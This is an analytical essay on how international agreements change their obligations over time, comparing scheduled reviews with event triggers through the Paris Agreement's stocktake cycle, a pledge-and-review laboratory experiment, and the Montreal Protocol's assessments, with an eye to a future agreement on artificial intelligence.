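# Scheduled reviews and event triggers in international agreements, and which suits AI

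## How treaty obligations are made to change over time

Most international agreements run indefinitely, but the problems they address keep changing. States have two main ways to plan for this when they write an agreement. In a scheduled review, the parties assess progress on a date fixed in the agreement and may change their obligations. An event trigger is a rule that changes obligations when a stated event occurs or a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Agreements on climate, the ozone layer, rivers, disease, fisheries and weapons have used one or the other, and some have used both. Governments that want an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice under harder conditions, because AI systems can become much more capable in the time it takes to convene a conference.

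Suppose a treaty between the countries around a lake caps each country's discharge of a certain chemical at 100 tonnes a year. In one version, the parties meet every five years, read a report on the state of the lake and decide whether to lower the cap. In the other, the cap automatically falls to 70 tonnes as soon as the concentration of the chemical in the water exceeds 10 micrograms per litre.

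If the concentration passes 10 a year after a review meeting, parties relying on reviews are not due to discuss it for another four years, and they may then fail to agree. With the threshold, the cut follows once somebody has measured the water and confirmed the reading. But the threshold is useless if the fish are dying of a different chemical that nobody foresaw when drafting the treaty, whereas the parties can at least put that chemical on the agenda of a review meeting.

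### Four parts and two choices

Both versions of the lake treaty have the same four parts. First, someone reviews the situation at certain times. Second, they measure an indicator, which in other agreements might be a reservoir level, a fish stock or an AI test score. The value of the indicator at which obligations change is the threshold. Third, a named body or a formula makes a determination, which is a formal finding that the indicator has crossed the threshold. Fourth, the determination has a consequence for the parties. The response lag is the time from the crossing of the threshold to the day the new obligation binds, and delay in any of the four parts adds to it.

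In the five-year review, the parties choose what to measure and report, assess the results themselves, and then have to agree on any response. The threshold relies instead on technicians who test the water for a single substance throughout the year. A laboratory or commission determines whether the threshold has been crossed, and the consequence is already written into the treaty.

Laid out like this, the familiar contrast between reviews and triggers turns out to mix two separate choices. The parties have to decide whether to look on fixed dates or continuously. They also have to decide whether to negotiate the response after they have seen the reading or to agree on it beforehand. Nothing ties these decisions together. The lake countries could sample the water once every three years and still apply an automatic cut. They could also monitor it daily and call an emergency conference after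 a bad reading, with nothing settled about what the conference will do. Real agreements occupy all four combinations:

| | Parties work out the response afterwards | Parties agree on the response beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **They look on fixed dates** | Paris Agreement (five-yearly stocktake, then new national pledges); Montreal Protocol (regular scientific assessments, then negotiated cuts) | Colorado River (a yearly reservoir forecast sets the water cuts); southern bluefin tuna (a formula sets the catch every three years) |
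| **They watch continuously** | Health emergencies (experts judge an outbreak, then advice follows) | Naval treaties of the 1930s (a rival's shipbuilding frees the others to build); Iran nuclear deal (a complaint can start the return of sanctions) |

Scheduled review in the ordinary sense occupies only the upper left cell. The right-hand column holds the event triggers, and half of them run on a calendar, so preferring automatic responses does not necessarily mean preferring constant monitoring. The table does not show who makes the determination or whether the result binds anyone, and both matter a great deal in practice. Who makes the determination is the main issue in health emergencies. The Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol share a cell, although parties to the first each set their own pledge and parties to the second negotiated binding cuts.

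### Tightening only, or loosening as well

The direction in which obligations can change also differs. A ratchet is a rule or expectation that obligations may become stricter but not weaker. The Paris Agreement has one, as it encourages each country to go further in every new pledge than in its last (Wiener and Felgenhauer 2024, *The Evolving International Climate Change Regime*). A loosening trigger, which some AI papers call a "relaxation condition", is an event trigger that relaxes or ends an obligation.

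If the lake treaty restored the 100-tonne cap whenever the concentration fell back below 10, a reading that wobbled around 10 would move the cap up and down from month to month, and no factory could plan for it. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the threshold for loosening below the one for tightening. The cap falls to 70 tonnes when the concentration passes 10, say, but returns to 100 only when it has dropped under 7. (Where a low reading is the danger, as with a reservoir, the gap runs the other way.)

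A ratchet prevents parties from weakening their obligations when domestic pressure tempts them to. But nobody knows at the outset whether the threshold is in the right place, and states that cannot undo a mistake will probably insist on a weaker obligation to begin with. The reason for loosening an obligation also matters. Restoring the lake cap because the water is clean rewards success, but releasing a navy from its limits because a rival has started building battleships means that the agreement is failing, even if the release stops the remaining parties from withdrawing altogether.

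### Adaptive regulation

Lawyers and economists have studied the same problem, mainly within single countries, as adaptive regulation. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, define it as a regulatory process that allows learning and policy changes over time, through adjustments that draw on data collection and analysis. Wiener and Tyler Felgenhauer describe a spectrum from decisions that stand forever to rules that adjust at once to all new information, with real policies somewhere between. Some updating is unplanned, as when a crisis forces a government to act. Planned updating may be discretionary, with a regulator adopting an expert committee's judgement, or automated, with a trigger value written in from the start. Wiener and Felgenhauer's example of automated updating is an emissions market that releases extra permits from a reserve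 when the permit price exceeds a set level.

Bennear and Wiener use slightly different words for the same division. In their "planned" type, the regulator has to act each time, while their "intrinsic" type adjusts without any further decision. They compare the two on speed and breadth, and add a hybrid. A rule that adjusts by itself can be quick, but it can change only the things its drafters included. The first question in their decision tree is whether the balance of benefits and costs is likely to change considerably. If not, an ordinary fixed rule is enough. The next is whether there are enough data to set thresholds now, and another concerns the politics of change. The data question is difficult for any new technology, because the regulator may be most certain that a rule will need to change when nobody yet knows what threshold should trigger the change.

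In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American examples of planned reviews that combined a prior commitment to re-examine a rule from scratch with a systematic effort to gather new facts for the occasion. Of 32 federal initiatives that supposedly revisited existing rules, only five met both criteria. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened, or because it had not changed anything of substance. Six of these were policy statements promising reviews every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that an agency had carried out any of those reviews. Other programmes changed rules without collecting evidence. The road safety agency produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

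The best of the five survivors was the review of national air quality standards. The law requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to re-examine its limits for six pollutants every five years. The agency has missed that schedule, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. Still, McCray and colleagues found that the reviews had changed many of the standards, tightening some and relaxing others. For airborne particles, both the limit and the type of particle it covered changed. The standard first covered all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that the smaller particles did most of the harm. This seems to me the strongest evidence for reviews in this literature, because no automatic trigger could have changed what the standard measured. A trigger tied to total suspended particles would have kept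 using that measure after studies had shown it was the wrong one.

The air quality programme is an exception. Every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing regulations, but Bennear and Wiener (2021) report in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that progress has been slow. They partly blame a mismatch between the institutions that carry out reviews and the purpose of the reviews, which may be to check that a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn something for future regulation.

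*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) extends the idea to newer technologies. It recommends adaptive rules as the default because information is scarce at first and the technology keeps changing. It also warns that people may react to a regulation by circumventing it. This is a particular worry with a published threshold, because everyone can see the number they have to stay under. All this may add up to less independent support than it seems, because the circle of people involved is small. Wiener, Oye and Petersen all sat on the scientific committee of the January 2016 conference recorded in *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, a report by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC).

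Treaties are also harder to adapt than domestic rules. A regulator can impose a revised standard on an unwilling factory, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and a new obligation often requires their consent again. Few treaties have a court that can order an overdue review to begin. An event trigger avoids some of these problems because states consent to it once, at the start. This is its main advantage, but it also makes the trigger hard to negotiate, since each state has to accept a burden without knowing when it will begin.

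### When states do change their treaties

The broadest evidence on treaties themselves comes from *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023), which covers 371 environmental agreements that three or more states concluded between 1945 and 2015. It records every new protocol, amendment, and amendment to a protocol. By the end of 2015, the parties had formally changed 141 of the agreements (38 per cent) at least once. Some of the other 230 may have needed no change, and the study does not assess whether the changes were improvements. But treaty designers should probably assume that a treaty will stay as written unless something pushes the parties to act.

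Laurens and colleagues studied what leads states to revise treaties. They theorize that states can process only so much information and prefer what has worked before, so they revise a treaty only when they learn something that contradicts what they expected when they negotiated it. They may learn something new about what their partners want, how their partners behave, or the state of the environment. To test this theory, the researchers used event-history analysis, a family of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients go before a relapse. Here the event is a formal change to the treaty, and the time is measured afresh after each change. The model estimates hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 for some feature means that, at any given moment, parties are changing treaties with that feature at twice the rate of otherwise similar treaties without it.

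Participation had the clearest effects. Parties changed a treaty sooner and more often when its original signatories had failed to ratify it, with a hazard ratio of between 26 and 42 depending on the model. That ratio compares a treaty that none of the signatories ratified with one that all of them did. The coefficient in the full model implies that a shortfall of ten percentage points in ratification raises the rate of change by roughly 40 per cent. Treaties also changed sooner and more often when new members joined, with a hazard ratio of about 1.5 for each step on a logarithmic scale. Whaling shows how new members can change a treaty. Ten countries concluded the whaling convention of 1946 to manage the stocks they hunted. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no history of whaling, and that year they set the commercial catch limit at zero.

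The results on design are more mixed:

- Treaties with explicit provisions for amendments or additions changed at about twice the rate of those without. When the researchers separated amendments from protocols, the effect held only for amendments.
- A standing conference of the parties made no significant difference in the main model. It did once they removed extreme outliers; the most frequently changed treaty of all, the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, has no such body. It also did when they analysed protocols and amendments separately, with ratios of 3.4 and 4.6.
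- Committees of scientists and other stakeholders, and provisions for public participation, did not speed up change in any version of the model.

None of the variables records whether a treaty had a fixed review date or an event trigger, so the study cannot show which works better. It also leaves out informal change, such as the many conference resolutions that parties to the Inter-American sea turtle convention have used to add to it, without ever amending it, since 1996. The associations may not be causal, since states that expect to revise a treaty may design it differently from the start. The researchers controlled for the treaty's subject, the number of parties and how far the signatories' votes diverged at the United Nations, which reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

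Even so, the pattern suggests that a good scientific report may not be enough to get a review conference to act. States responded most visibly to news about each other. A regular meeting gives them a place to act on such news and an amendment clause gives them a procedure, but they still need a motive.

### Terms from AI

An AI agreement would need its own indicators, and four terms from the field come up repeatedly. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the label passes to newer models as the technology advances. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards are due, typically something like being able to give substantial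 help to someone making a biological weapon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Both training compute and time horizons could serve as the indicator in an event trigger. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. A time horizon is closer to what the parties would worry about, but testers can measure it only once the model exists.

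## The Paris Agreement: a review every five years

In December 2015, governments adopted the *Paris Agreement* under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). It aims to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The treaty sets no emission limit for any country. Each party writes its own pledge, formally a "nationally determined contribution", and the parties rely on a scheduled review every five years to bring those pledges into line with the goal. They have now completed one round of review and new pledges, giving a record of how quickly the design works and how much it changes.

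### How one cycle works

The cycle starts with the global stocktake under Article 14, in which the parties' annual conference (COP) assesses their collective progress towards the treaty's goals. The first stocktake took place in 2023, and another is due every five years unless the parties decide otherwise. Article 14 does not provide for assessing parties individually.

Countries then submit new pledges, as Article 4.9 requires them to do every five years. The stocktake's outcome should inform these pledges. A separate conference decision requires countries to submit them nine to twelve months before the relevant conference, so that the treaty's secretariat has time to add them up.

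Under the ratchet in Article 4.3, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the country's current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". Treaties usually use "shall" for legal duties, as this one does for the duty to submit a pledge, so "will" reads more like a firm expectation. The agreement also names nobody to decide whether a given pledge is a progression. Article 4.11 allows a party to strengthen its pledge at any time, but no clause provides for weakening one.

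The stocktake cannot set or change any country's target. Its only legal effect is that its outcome "shall inform" the parties as they update their pledges "in a nationally determined manner". Experts review each country's reports and point out areas for improvement. The treaty also has a compliance committee, but Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The treaty therefore has fixed review dates and a quantity to measure, the gap between projected emissions and the emissions compatible with the goal. It sets no threshold for that gap, and each government decides how to respond to a bad result.

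Any party can request an extraordinary session to discuss bad news between the five-yearly reviews. The session goes ahead if a third of the parties support the request within six months, but it does not have to produce a result. The treaty's only true event trigger concerned its own entry into force, which followed 30 days after at least 55 parties with an estimated 55 per cent of global emissions had ratified it. Enough parties had ratified within eleven months of the Paris conference.

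### The first cycle, from 2023 to 2026

The first stocktake ended at the Dubai conference in 2023. According to allAfrica (2026), it helped spur agreements to triple the world's renewable energy capacity, double the rate of efficiency gains and speed up the transition away from fossil fuels. These were calls to the parties as a group, and no party was assigned a share of the tripling.

The new pledges, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025, but about 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle' on expected warming*). The UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) counted 64 new pledges by 30 September 2025, from parties with about 30 per cent of global emissions in 2019. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which publishes a yearly report on the gap between pledges and goals, put the share of emissions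 at 63 per cent for the same date. Its figure was higher because it included parties that had only announced a target, as Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* explains. These included China, the European Union and Turkey, which probably account for most of the difference. On either count, two thirds of the parties still had no new pledge seven months after the deadline.

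Most parties did eventually submit new pledges. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft conference text, puts the number at 167 by 18 November 2026. The delay still did some harm, because the early deadline is meant to give the secretariat time to tell the conference what the pledges add up to. In 2025 the secretariat had to warn that the set of pledges was too limited for it to draw wide-ranging global conclusions.

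In the secretariat's sample, 88 per cent of parties reported that the stocktake had informed their pledges, and 80 per cent explained how. These are the governments' own accounts, and there is reason to discount them. According to Tandon and Keating, only about a third of the plans submitted by the end of September expressed support for the transition away from fossil fuels, the most contested call made in Dubai. Governments seem to have picked the parts of the stocktake that suited them, which the treaty allows.

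Parties complied better with the progression rule, at least in their pledges. In the same sample, 89 per cent of parties set targets for their whole economy, up from 81 per cent in the previous round. The secretariat projected that these parties' combined emissions in 2035 would be 17 per cent below the 2019 level and 6 per cent below the level that their earlier pledges implied for 2030, which is a small improvement for five years.

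The cycle did almost nothing to raise targets for 2030, although any country could have responded to the stocktake by strengthening its existing one. UNEP found in 2025 that 13 countries, which together produce less than 1 per cent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets, and that no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its own. A year later, Mexico was the only G20 member that had. The main product of a review that ended in 2023 was therefore a set of targets for 2035. Even if every country had submitted its new pledge on time, the pledges would have come more than a year after the review's finding, and the new targets would have fallen due twelve years after it.

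### What the pledges add up to

The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian (2026) gives the main figures from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, published in October 2026. UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. It therefore measured the pledges against the lowest-overshoot pathway it could still find, in which warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls.

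| | Cut in global emissions if countries fully carry out their pledges | Cut on the lowest-overshoot pathway |
|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** (from 2025 levels) | 5–8% | 18% |
| **By 2035** (from 2025 levels) | 11–15% | 45% |

Countries have pledged between a quarter and a third of the cut needed for 2035. UNEP projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term net-zero targets. Only six G20 members are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. One of them is India, which can meet its target while its total emissions rise, because the target is for emissions relative to the size of its economy. Targets like this would make "progression" hard to judge even if someone were responsible for judging it.

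The 2.6°C figure is worse than the 2.3 to 2.5°C that UNEP had projected for full implementation a year earlier. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, attributed the change to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions (NDTV, 2026). The withdrawal also made the gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would deliver appear to narrow, largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge with projections from current American policies. This matters for any plan to attach an automatic consequence to the gap, because the gap can shrink when a large emitter leaves.

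UNEP also estimated that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1°C to peak warming. A review cycle in which nothing improves would therefore add roughly that much. This is serious, and some of the damage may be irreversible, but the warming builds up slowly enough that a review in 2028 can still be useful even after a failed review in 2023.

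### The second stocktake and the dispute over its evidence

Governments launched the second stocktake on 18 November 2026 at COP31, the annual conference, in Antalya, Turkey. It ends at COP33 in 2028 and is the last stocktake before 2030. *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) describes an early split over its purpose. Developed countries want to use it to press for a faster end to fossil fuels, to keep the overshoot brief, while developing countries want grants, technology and recognition of who caused climate change.

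They also disagree about what evidence the stocktake will have. Article 14 calls for "the best available science". For three decades the main source has been the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for which hundreds of scientists assess published research. Its 195 member governments have to agree on a timetable for the next set of reports. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, they failed to do so for the sixth time running, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

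Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and Iran among the countries that want two of the three reports, one on the impacts of climate change and one on ways to cut emissions, in 2029, after the stocktake has ended. China also favours a later date. Supporters of delay argue that a compressed schedule shuts out scientists from poorer countries, some of whom cannot take time off from their regular jobs for unpaid IPCC work. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya on the panel, argues in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". But the group of least developed countries, which has as much reason as anyone to care about inclusion, wants the reports in time for the stocktake. So do many European and small-island states, and ministers from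 35 countries signed a letter criticising "entrenched interests".

The meeting narrowed its choices to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Two of them would deliver all three reports before the November 2028 conference. However, the technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts go through the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under all four timetables only the physical science report would be out by then. The report on cutting emissions would appear in September 2028 at the earliest, so even the countries pressing for speed are asking for a timetable that would get it to ministers in time but miss the technical phase. The IPCC's secretariat asked delegates to keep 1 to 3 December 2026 free for a resumed online session.

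This is a weakness of scheduled reviews in general. The evidence can arrive late even when the review date is fixed, so a government that expects an unwelcome finding may be able to delay the report instead of openly opposing the review. Whether any government is doing so here is disputed, but a delay would have the same effect on the stocktake whether or not it was deliberate.

At COP31, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an "Antalya pact", a pair of cover decisions, which are the general political statements that accompany a conference's technical decisions. Parties adopt them by consensus. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the last draft, which acknowledged that warming would overshoot 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's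 *COP31* (2026) also lists the UK among the objectors and describes the conference as the longest in the history of the talks.

Accounts of the deadlock differ. Sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU had then raised objections about trade. The EU said it could not support a text that weakened earlier commitments. Because agreement required consensus, countries that wanted a stronger text could block it, as could those that wanted a weaker one.

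The collapse matters less than it might seem, because the parties still agreed on 36 other agenda items and the pact would not have changed any national target. An earlier draft only urged countries to "strive to overachieve" their existing targets. The greater concern is that the same conference must agree, again by consensus, on the conclusions of the stocktake in 2028.

### The case for the Paris design

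Defenders of the Agreement point first to the warming projections. *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025), from the American climate policy think tank C2ES, puts projected warming by the end of the century at 3.7 to 4.8°C before Paris and 2.6 to 2.8°C now. Some comparisons exaggerate the improvement by setting the policies of 2015 against today's promises, but projections have also fallen when policies are compared with policies. UNEP estimates that the policies in place in 2015 would have led to just under 4°C, against 2.8°C for current policies. *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025), from Climate Action Tracker, a group that rates governments' climate plans, reports a fall from 3.6°C to about 2.6°C. Avoiding a full degree of warming would be a very large achievement for any treaty.

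It is unclear how much of this the treaty caused. Climate Action Tracker believes the Paris Agreement drove national reforms that probably would not have happened otherwise, and UNEP has called it "pivotal". But solar capacity also grew seven times faster than UNEP projected in its 2015 scenarios. The treaty may have encouraged that investment, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

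The timing casts doubt on how much the review contributed, because most of the fall in projected warming came before the first stocktake in 2023. According to Climate Action Tracker, nearly all the improvement came in the first five years or so, and the projections have barely moved since about 2021. The common goal and the early rounds of pledges may well deserve credit. UNEP attributed a further 0.2°C of improvement in 2025 to new policies and targets together, so the later pledges had some value, although it expected the American withdrawal to cancel half of that improvement.

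The second part of the defence is the Agreement's wide membership. It had 195 parties in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). The loose design most likely explains this, because a government could join without accepting a target set by others and faced no penalty for missing its own. Stricter terms would probably have kept some large emitters out, and deep cuts by a few countries could achieve less than shallow cuts by nearly all of them.

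But lenient terms do not guarantee that countries will stay. The United States has withdrawn twice, even though the agreement let it set its own target. Its second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, a year after it gave notice, as Article 28 allows. The US is the world's second-largest emitter, and its emissions rose more than any other country's in 2025.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

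The Paris Agreement depends on peer pressure. Governments see each other's pledges and results, and the hope is that they will do more to avoid looking bad. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in 39 groups of five.

Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. The black chips stood for cheap emission cuts and the red ones for an expensive technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air, although the instructions never mentioned climate. Every contributed chip, of either colour, paid €0.05 to each member of the group. A catastrophe costing every player €20 was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Above 50, the probability fell linearly to zero, so a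 group contributing Q chips faced a probability of (100 − Q)/50.

With these payoffs, the group gains from every red chip contributed, but the chip's owner does better by keeping it. Above 50 chips, each additional red chip lowers the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player. With the ordinary €0.05 return, the chip brings each player €0.45 and the five of them €2.25, but it costs its owner €1. Players also received €19 each that they could not contribute. Including this money, each player would end with €24 under full cooperation and €14.50 under pure self-interest.

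The game followed the order of a climate negotiation. Each player proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Players then announced non-binding individual pledges and finally contributed chips in two stages. Everyone could see everyone else's figures after each stage. One set of groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and the group was shown each player's average grade. Some groups did this after the pledges, some between the two contribution stages, and some at the end. The grades did not affect payments.

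Review raised players' promises more than their contributions. Targets were significantly higher than without review when the review came after the pledges or at the very end. Pledges were higher in all three versions, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Contributions did not differ significantly in any version. They rose most when the review came at the very end, averaging about 69 chips instead of 58, an increase of 19 per cent. That lowered the probability of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent.

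Barrett and Dannenberg describe the effect on contributions as relatively small, but the result could be read more favourably. A fall of 22 percentage points in the risk of disaster would be well worth having, and with about ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect of that size (p = 0.112). Even so, a 62 per cent risk is still bad, and contributions varied widely among groups with grading at the end, from 25 to 95 chips.

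The result depended much more on free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg defined as players who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had only one free rider among them, while the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 each. The other players in those six groups cut back in the second stage when they saw what the free riders were doing, and bad grades did not solve this problem.

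In both the experiment and the climate record, goals exceed pledges and pledges exceed action. The largest shortfall in the experiment was between pledges and action, while for countries it is between goals and pledges. Across all 39 student groups, the average target was about 91 chips and the average total of pledges was about 85, but they then failed to deliver what they had promised. Countries have promised a third or less of the 2035 cut, and the further gap between their promises and their policies accounts for about 0.2°C of warming by 2100. Governments may be more cautious than students because a national target can end up in domestic law. If so, peer pressure on pledges could have more effect in reality than in the laboratory, since a higher pledge is more likely to be kept.

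Other differences favour the sceptics. Five students with identical chips could easily compare their efforts, whereas nearly two hundred countries state their targets in different units. The experiment also did not test the ratchet, because after three practice rounds the students played only once for money and had no later round in which to pledge more.

Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review harms cooperation, and they did not recommend abandoning it. They argued that governments should add agreements on particular gases and sectors, and that these should give reluctant countries a reason to take part. Their example was an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, then under negotiation, to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Scheduled assessments under the protocol had already led to binding cuts.

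## The Montreal Protocol: scheduled assessments that led to binding cuts

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted it in September 1987, mainly to control chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Like the Paris Agreement, it depends on scheduled reviews, but its parties have responded to bad findings by agreeing on cuts that bind them all. They have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

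### How an assessment reaches the parties

Article 6 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires the parties to assess their controls starting in 1990 and "at least every four years thereafter". They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels report through the treaty's secretariat. Because four years is the maximum gap, the parties can ask for an assessment sooner.

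Three panels now do this work. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports how much of each chemical is in the atmosphere, whether that matches what countries say they produce, and when the ozone layer is likely to recover. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the damage that extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops, ecosystems and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines whether industries can manage without a chemical and what the change would cost. TEAP also reports every year, partly because it evaluates countries' requests for exemptions. The parties therefore hear about new substitutes well before the next four-yearly assessment.

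The scientific report takes about two years to prepare. The timetable that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published for the 2026 edition starts with a discussion paper in 2024, followed by two drafts, an external review and a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 on the executive summary. Scientists settle the wording of that summary themselves, so governments have much less opportunity to delay the evidence than they have at the IPCC.

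A working group of the parties questions the experts in the middle of the year, and the parties make decisions at their annual meeting, usually in the autumn. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes the questioning over a May 2026 TEAP report on how much money developing countries would need. Delegates in Bangkok spent several sessions asking TEAP members about their assumptions, then drew up guidance for a supplementary report. The parties decided in November, six months after the first report.

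Parties can tighten controls on a chemical that the treaty already covers without ratifying anything new, but adding a chemical takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify.

### From halving CFCs to ending them

The modest first schedule required developed countries to freeze their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and cut it by 50 per cent from July 1998. Under an unusual clause, the last cut would apply unless the parties decided otherwise in the light of the Article 6 assessments, by a two-thirds majority that also accounted for two thirds of the parties' consumption. Supporters of that cut therefore did not have to secure agreement to it again.

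The parties never used the clause, because the assessments showed that deeper cuts were needed. The first panel reports, in 1989, concluded that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country complied with the 1987 cuts. The second reports, only two years later, found that ozone was also thinning over the populated middle latitudes in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors.

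| Decision | Evidence available | Evidence to decision | New limit for developed countries | Decision to binding date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal, September 1987** | International assessment published in early 1986, before the panels existed | About a year and a half | 50% cut from July 1998 | Nearly 11 years |
| **London, June 1990** | First panel reports, 1989 | Less than a year | Phase-out from January 2000 | 9½ years |
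| **Copenhagen, November 1992** | Second panel reports, late 1991 | About a year | Phase-out from January 1996 | Just over 3 years |

Developed countries therefore had to give up CFCs, apart from a few exempted uses such as asthma inhalers, two and a half years before their original deadline for halving them.

The parties took about a year to decide after each round of panel reports, but the second decision gave industry less time to comply. The London schedule included a 50 per cent cut from January 1995, four and a half years after the meeting, while Copenhagen brought in a 75 per cent cut after thirteen months. Governments could require this in 1992 because manufacturers had by then found replacements for many uses. The review calendar determined when governments would meet to consider new evidence, but the state of the technology probably had more influence on the dates they chose for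 the cuts.

This fast sequence started slowly. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, scientists warned about CFCs in the early 1970s and negotiations began in 1981. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up cooperation on research without requiring any cuts. Governments took well over a decade to accept an obligation, which regular assessments then helped them strengthen.

### Why governments acted on the findings

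Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme who helped broker the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. According to *Climate action whose time is here*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express that recounts a 2006 conversation with him, limited early cuts gave governments the confidence to accept harder ones. The article also credits the expert panels, the binding schedules that encouraged industry to invest, and the extra time and money for developing countries. These explanations are plausible, but the CFC phase-out had all these advantages at once, so its history alone cannot show which ones mattered.

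A better test is to compare CFCs with other chemicals considered by the same parties and panels. Industry adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and they harm the climate rather than the ozone layer. Small island states proposed adding them to the treaty in 2009, and the parties did so in October 2016 with the Kigali Amendment. It commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). That deadline is 31 years after the amendment, whereas developed countries ended CFCs nine years after the original treaty. By July 2026, 173 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

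Efforts to control nitrous oxide have made even less progress. In July 2026, Lesotho asked the working group to request information from the panels, calling the gas the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls. Lesotho later withdrew the proposal but may try again. Most nitrous oxide from human activity comes from farming, especially fertilised soil, so a limit would affect millions of farmers. In the 1980s, by contrast, a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Some of them could also sell the replacements, so they had a reason to accept a ban once the new products were ready.

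The review system has been much the same for all these gases, but the results range from a rapid ban to no control at all, which suggests that regular assessment is not enough by itself. Laurens and colleagues likewise found that scientific committees did not make environmental treaties change faster. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, which makes it more like nitrous oxide than like CFCs, and the Paris parties would probably have struggled even with Montreal's panels and procedures.

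Still, the treaty had features that made it easier to turn findings into cuts, including a common schedule. Countries in the same group share deadlines, and all countries report in the same units. The treaty counts a country's consumption of a chemical as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. Officials can therefore check compliance from a few numbers, which they cannot do with the Paris pledges.

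Trade rules gave countries a reason to join and stay. Article 4 restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. The parties later extended these restrictions to newer obligations. In 1997, for example, they banned trade in the pesticide methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the amendment controlling it.

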